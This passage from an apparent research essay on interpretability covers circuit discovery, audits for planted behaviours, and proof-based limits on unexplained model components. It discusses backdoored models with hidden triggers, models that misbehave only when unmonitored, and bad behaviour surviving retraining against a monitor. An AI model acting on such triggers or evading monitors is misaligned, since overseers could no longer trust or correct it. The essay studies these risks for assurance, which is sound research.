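Marks and colleagues also generated thousands of circuits automatically, by grouping pieces of text and searching for a circuit for each group. The circuit for one group, in which the model predicts "to" before a verb, contained two mechanisms, although the group looked like a single behaviour. One mechanism was for words that can take an infinitive, and the other was for objects of verbs or prepositions. That is a useful lead for an investigator, although the researchers regard evaluating these circuits as an open problem.

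A stricter test would be an audit, in which investigators look for a behaviour that someone else has planted in the model. Suppose the model has been trained to recommend one airline whenever a user mentions a holiday. An investigator might find a latent that detects holidays without discovering the recommendation. Separate marks for the trigger, the effect and the mechanism would record this finding, but not how useful it is. Researchers could measure its usefulness by giving the latent to a second team and seeing how much sooner they find the rest than a team without it. LACUNA plants content at known locations, but the methods it tests receive the data to forget in advance, so it tests removal rather than discovery.

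### Ruling a behaviour out

When the goal is to show that a model will not do something, missing a component of the circuit can invalidate the argument, whereas wrongly including one only adds work. Mislabeling a component's role is dangerous when it makes a harmful component look harmless. Describing the circuit in coarse units can have the same effect, because an attention head whose main role is harmless may do something else on rare inputs.

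High recall does not solve this problem, since it measures only how many known parts a method found. Write the model's preference for a forbidden output on input x as

m(x) = k(x) + u(x)

where k is the contribution of the parts that researchers understand and u is everything else. The model avoids the output when m is below zero. If researchers have shown that k(x) is at most −3 for every input, they still need to show that u(x) is always below 3. A recall of 0.95 gives no such limit, because the remaining parts could contribute nothing on a million ordinary prompts and 10 on a prompt with a particular password.

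Testing helps only with prompts like those in the test. If 10,000 random prompts produce no failure, a researcher can be 95% confident that the failure rate on that kind of prompt is below about 3 in 10,000. The researcher still learns little about prompts that an attacker chooses.

Sparse autoencoders leave a gap of this kind because they do not reconstruct activations perfectly. Marks and colleagues include the remaining error in their circuits as extra nodes. When they removed the error nodes for the residual stream, the model's performance on verb agreement collapsed. Important information evidently passes through parts that nobody can yet interpret, and an unwanted behaviour could depend on the same parts even if every latent had a correct label.

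Researchers can check smaller circuits more thoroughly. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) trains the model further so that a chosen behaviour depends on fewer components, while limiting the loss of other abilities. The paper tests four behaviours in eight models. In 30 of the 32 cases, the new circuits were smaller than those EAP-IG found in the original models, by an average factor of 8.1 at similar accuracy. The improvement came from the training, since the same search without it did worse than EAP-IG in 29 of the 32 cases.

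Testing components in pairs can reveal two that back each other up. But the number of pairs in a circuit grows with the square of its size, and the number of subsets doubles with every added component. Checking every pair in the original circuits would have taken a median of 55 times as many ablations as in the condensed ones. These checks also cover only a behaviour that researchers have already named, in a model they have altered. If the developer deployed the altered model, the checks would support a claim about it, but they could not rule out an unrelated behaviour elsewhere in the network.

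A mathematical proof can cover every input, including untested ones, and partial understanding can make such a proof easier. Suppose the unknown part u in the example above consists of eight heads. Without understanding them, researchers can prove from the weights only that each adds at most 0.5, for a total of 4, above the limit of 3. If they study one head enough to prove that it adds at most 0.1, the total drops to 3.6.

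| Heads understood | Proven limit on u | Enough to rule out the output? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | No |
| 1 | 3.6 | No |
| 2 | 3.2 | No |
| 3 | 2.8 | Yes |

Each explained head improves the bound, but the guarantee holds only once the third is explained. The other five of the eight heads can remain unexplained. The limits must hold for any input a head might receive, including unusual signals from the other heads, so they are hard to prove for large models.

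Understanding how a model works can also reduce the number of cases a proof has to check. A toy model with 64 tokens and prompts of four tokens has about 16.8 million possible prompts. If researchers can prove that the order of the tokens does not affect the answer, they need to check only 766,480 combinations. For a language model with a large vocabulary and long prompts, the same reduction would still leave far too many cases, so researchers would need much stronger facts about the model.

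### Partial or near-complete understanding

These four uses are relevant to a wider disagreement about what interpretability research should aim for. Some researchers take the pragmatic view that partial understanding is useful if it beats simpler methods at a practical task. Others have a more ambitious aim, because they think safety assurance eventually requires a near-complete account of how the model works.

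The pragmatic case for partial recovery is that people make safety decisions with incomplete information and can check whether a tool improves them. People used SHIFT to repair a biased classifier after interpreting only a few dozen latents. A full account of Gemma would have taken years longer and added little benefit for that task. Practical tests also show when an impressive explanation isn't useful. Researchers who postpone these tests until their explanations are complete may spend a long time on methods that never help anyone.

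Circuits can do poorly in such tests. Seth and colleagues removed 30% of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, using different methods to choose the least important parts, and measured how much of its accuracy on a yes-or-no question task remained. A standard method that estimates each part's effect on the model's loss kept 102.7% of the original accuracy. The best circuit method kept 98.6%, EAP-IG 57.1% and random selection 51.9%. Across ten selection methods, the more faithful circuits tended to keep less accuracy, with a correlation of −0.78. This was a compression task with one model and one seed, so it provides little direct evidence about safety. It does show that a high faithfulness score doesn't replace testing a circuit on the task it will be used for.

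Defenders of near-complete understanding can reply that practical tasks are least likely to include the most serious failures. A model might behave well on every available test and fail only on a rare trigger, or when it detects that it is not being monitored. Partial tools could even make matters worse, because developers who retrain a model until their monitor stops raising alarms may end up with a model whose bad behaviour runs through the parts the monitor does not cover. On this view, SHIFT's success was easy to confirm because the balanced labels already gave the correct answers, and assurance is most valuable when no such labels exist.

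This argument is strongest for ruling behaviours out and much weaker for the other three uses. It also depends on researchers being able to tell when an account is nearly complete. High recall against one reference doesn't measure completeness, because several circuits can explain the same behaviour in a trained model. High average faithfulness may also hide the rare cases that matter. The proof example suggests that a better standard is whether researchers can limit what the unexplained parts can do. They might manage that long before they can explain every part.

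An experiment could help decide between the two positions. Researchers would plant rare behaviours in some models, leave others clean, and give teams circuits that contain 50%, 75%, 90% or all of the relevant parts. Control teams would have the same time and the best simpler tools, such as classifiers on activations and large numbers of test prompts. Every team would try to find any planted behaviour, remove it and say whether the model was safe. The behaviours would need triggers that no team could find just by sampling prompts.

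If teams with half of a circuit did better than the controls, and each further part helped, that would support the pragmatic view. If teams kept declaring unsafe models safe until they had almost the whole circuit, that would favour the ambitious view, at least for assurance. The experiment would need to be large, because even if a method caught the planted behaviour in 300 out of 300 models, its true miss rate could still be about 1%.
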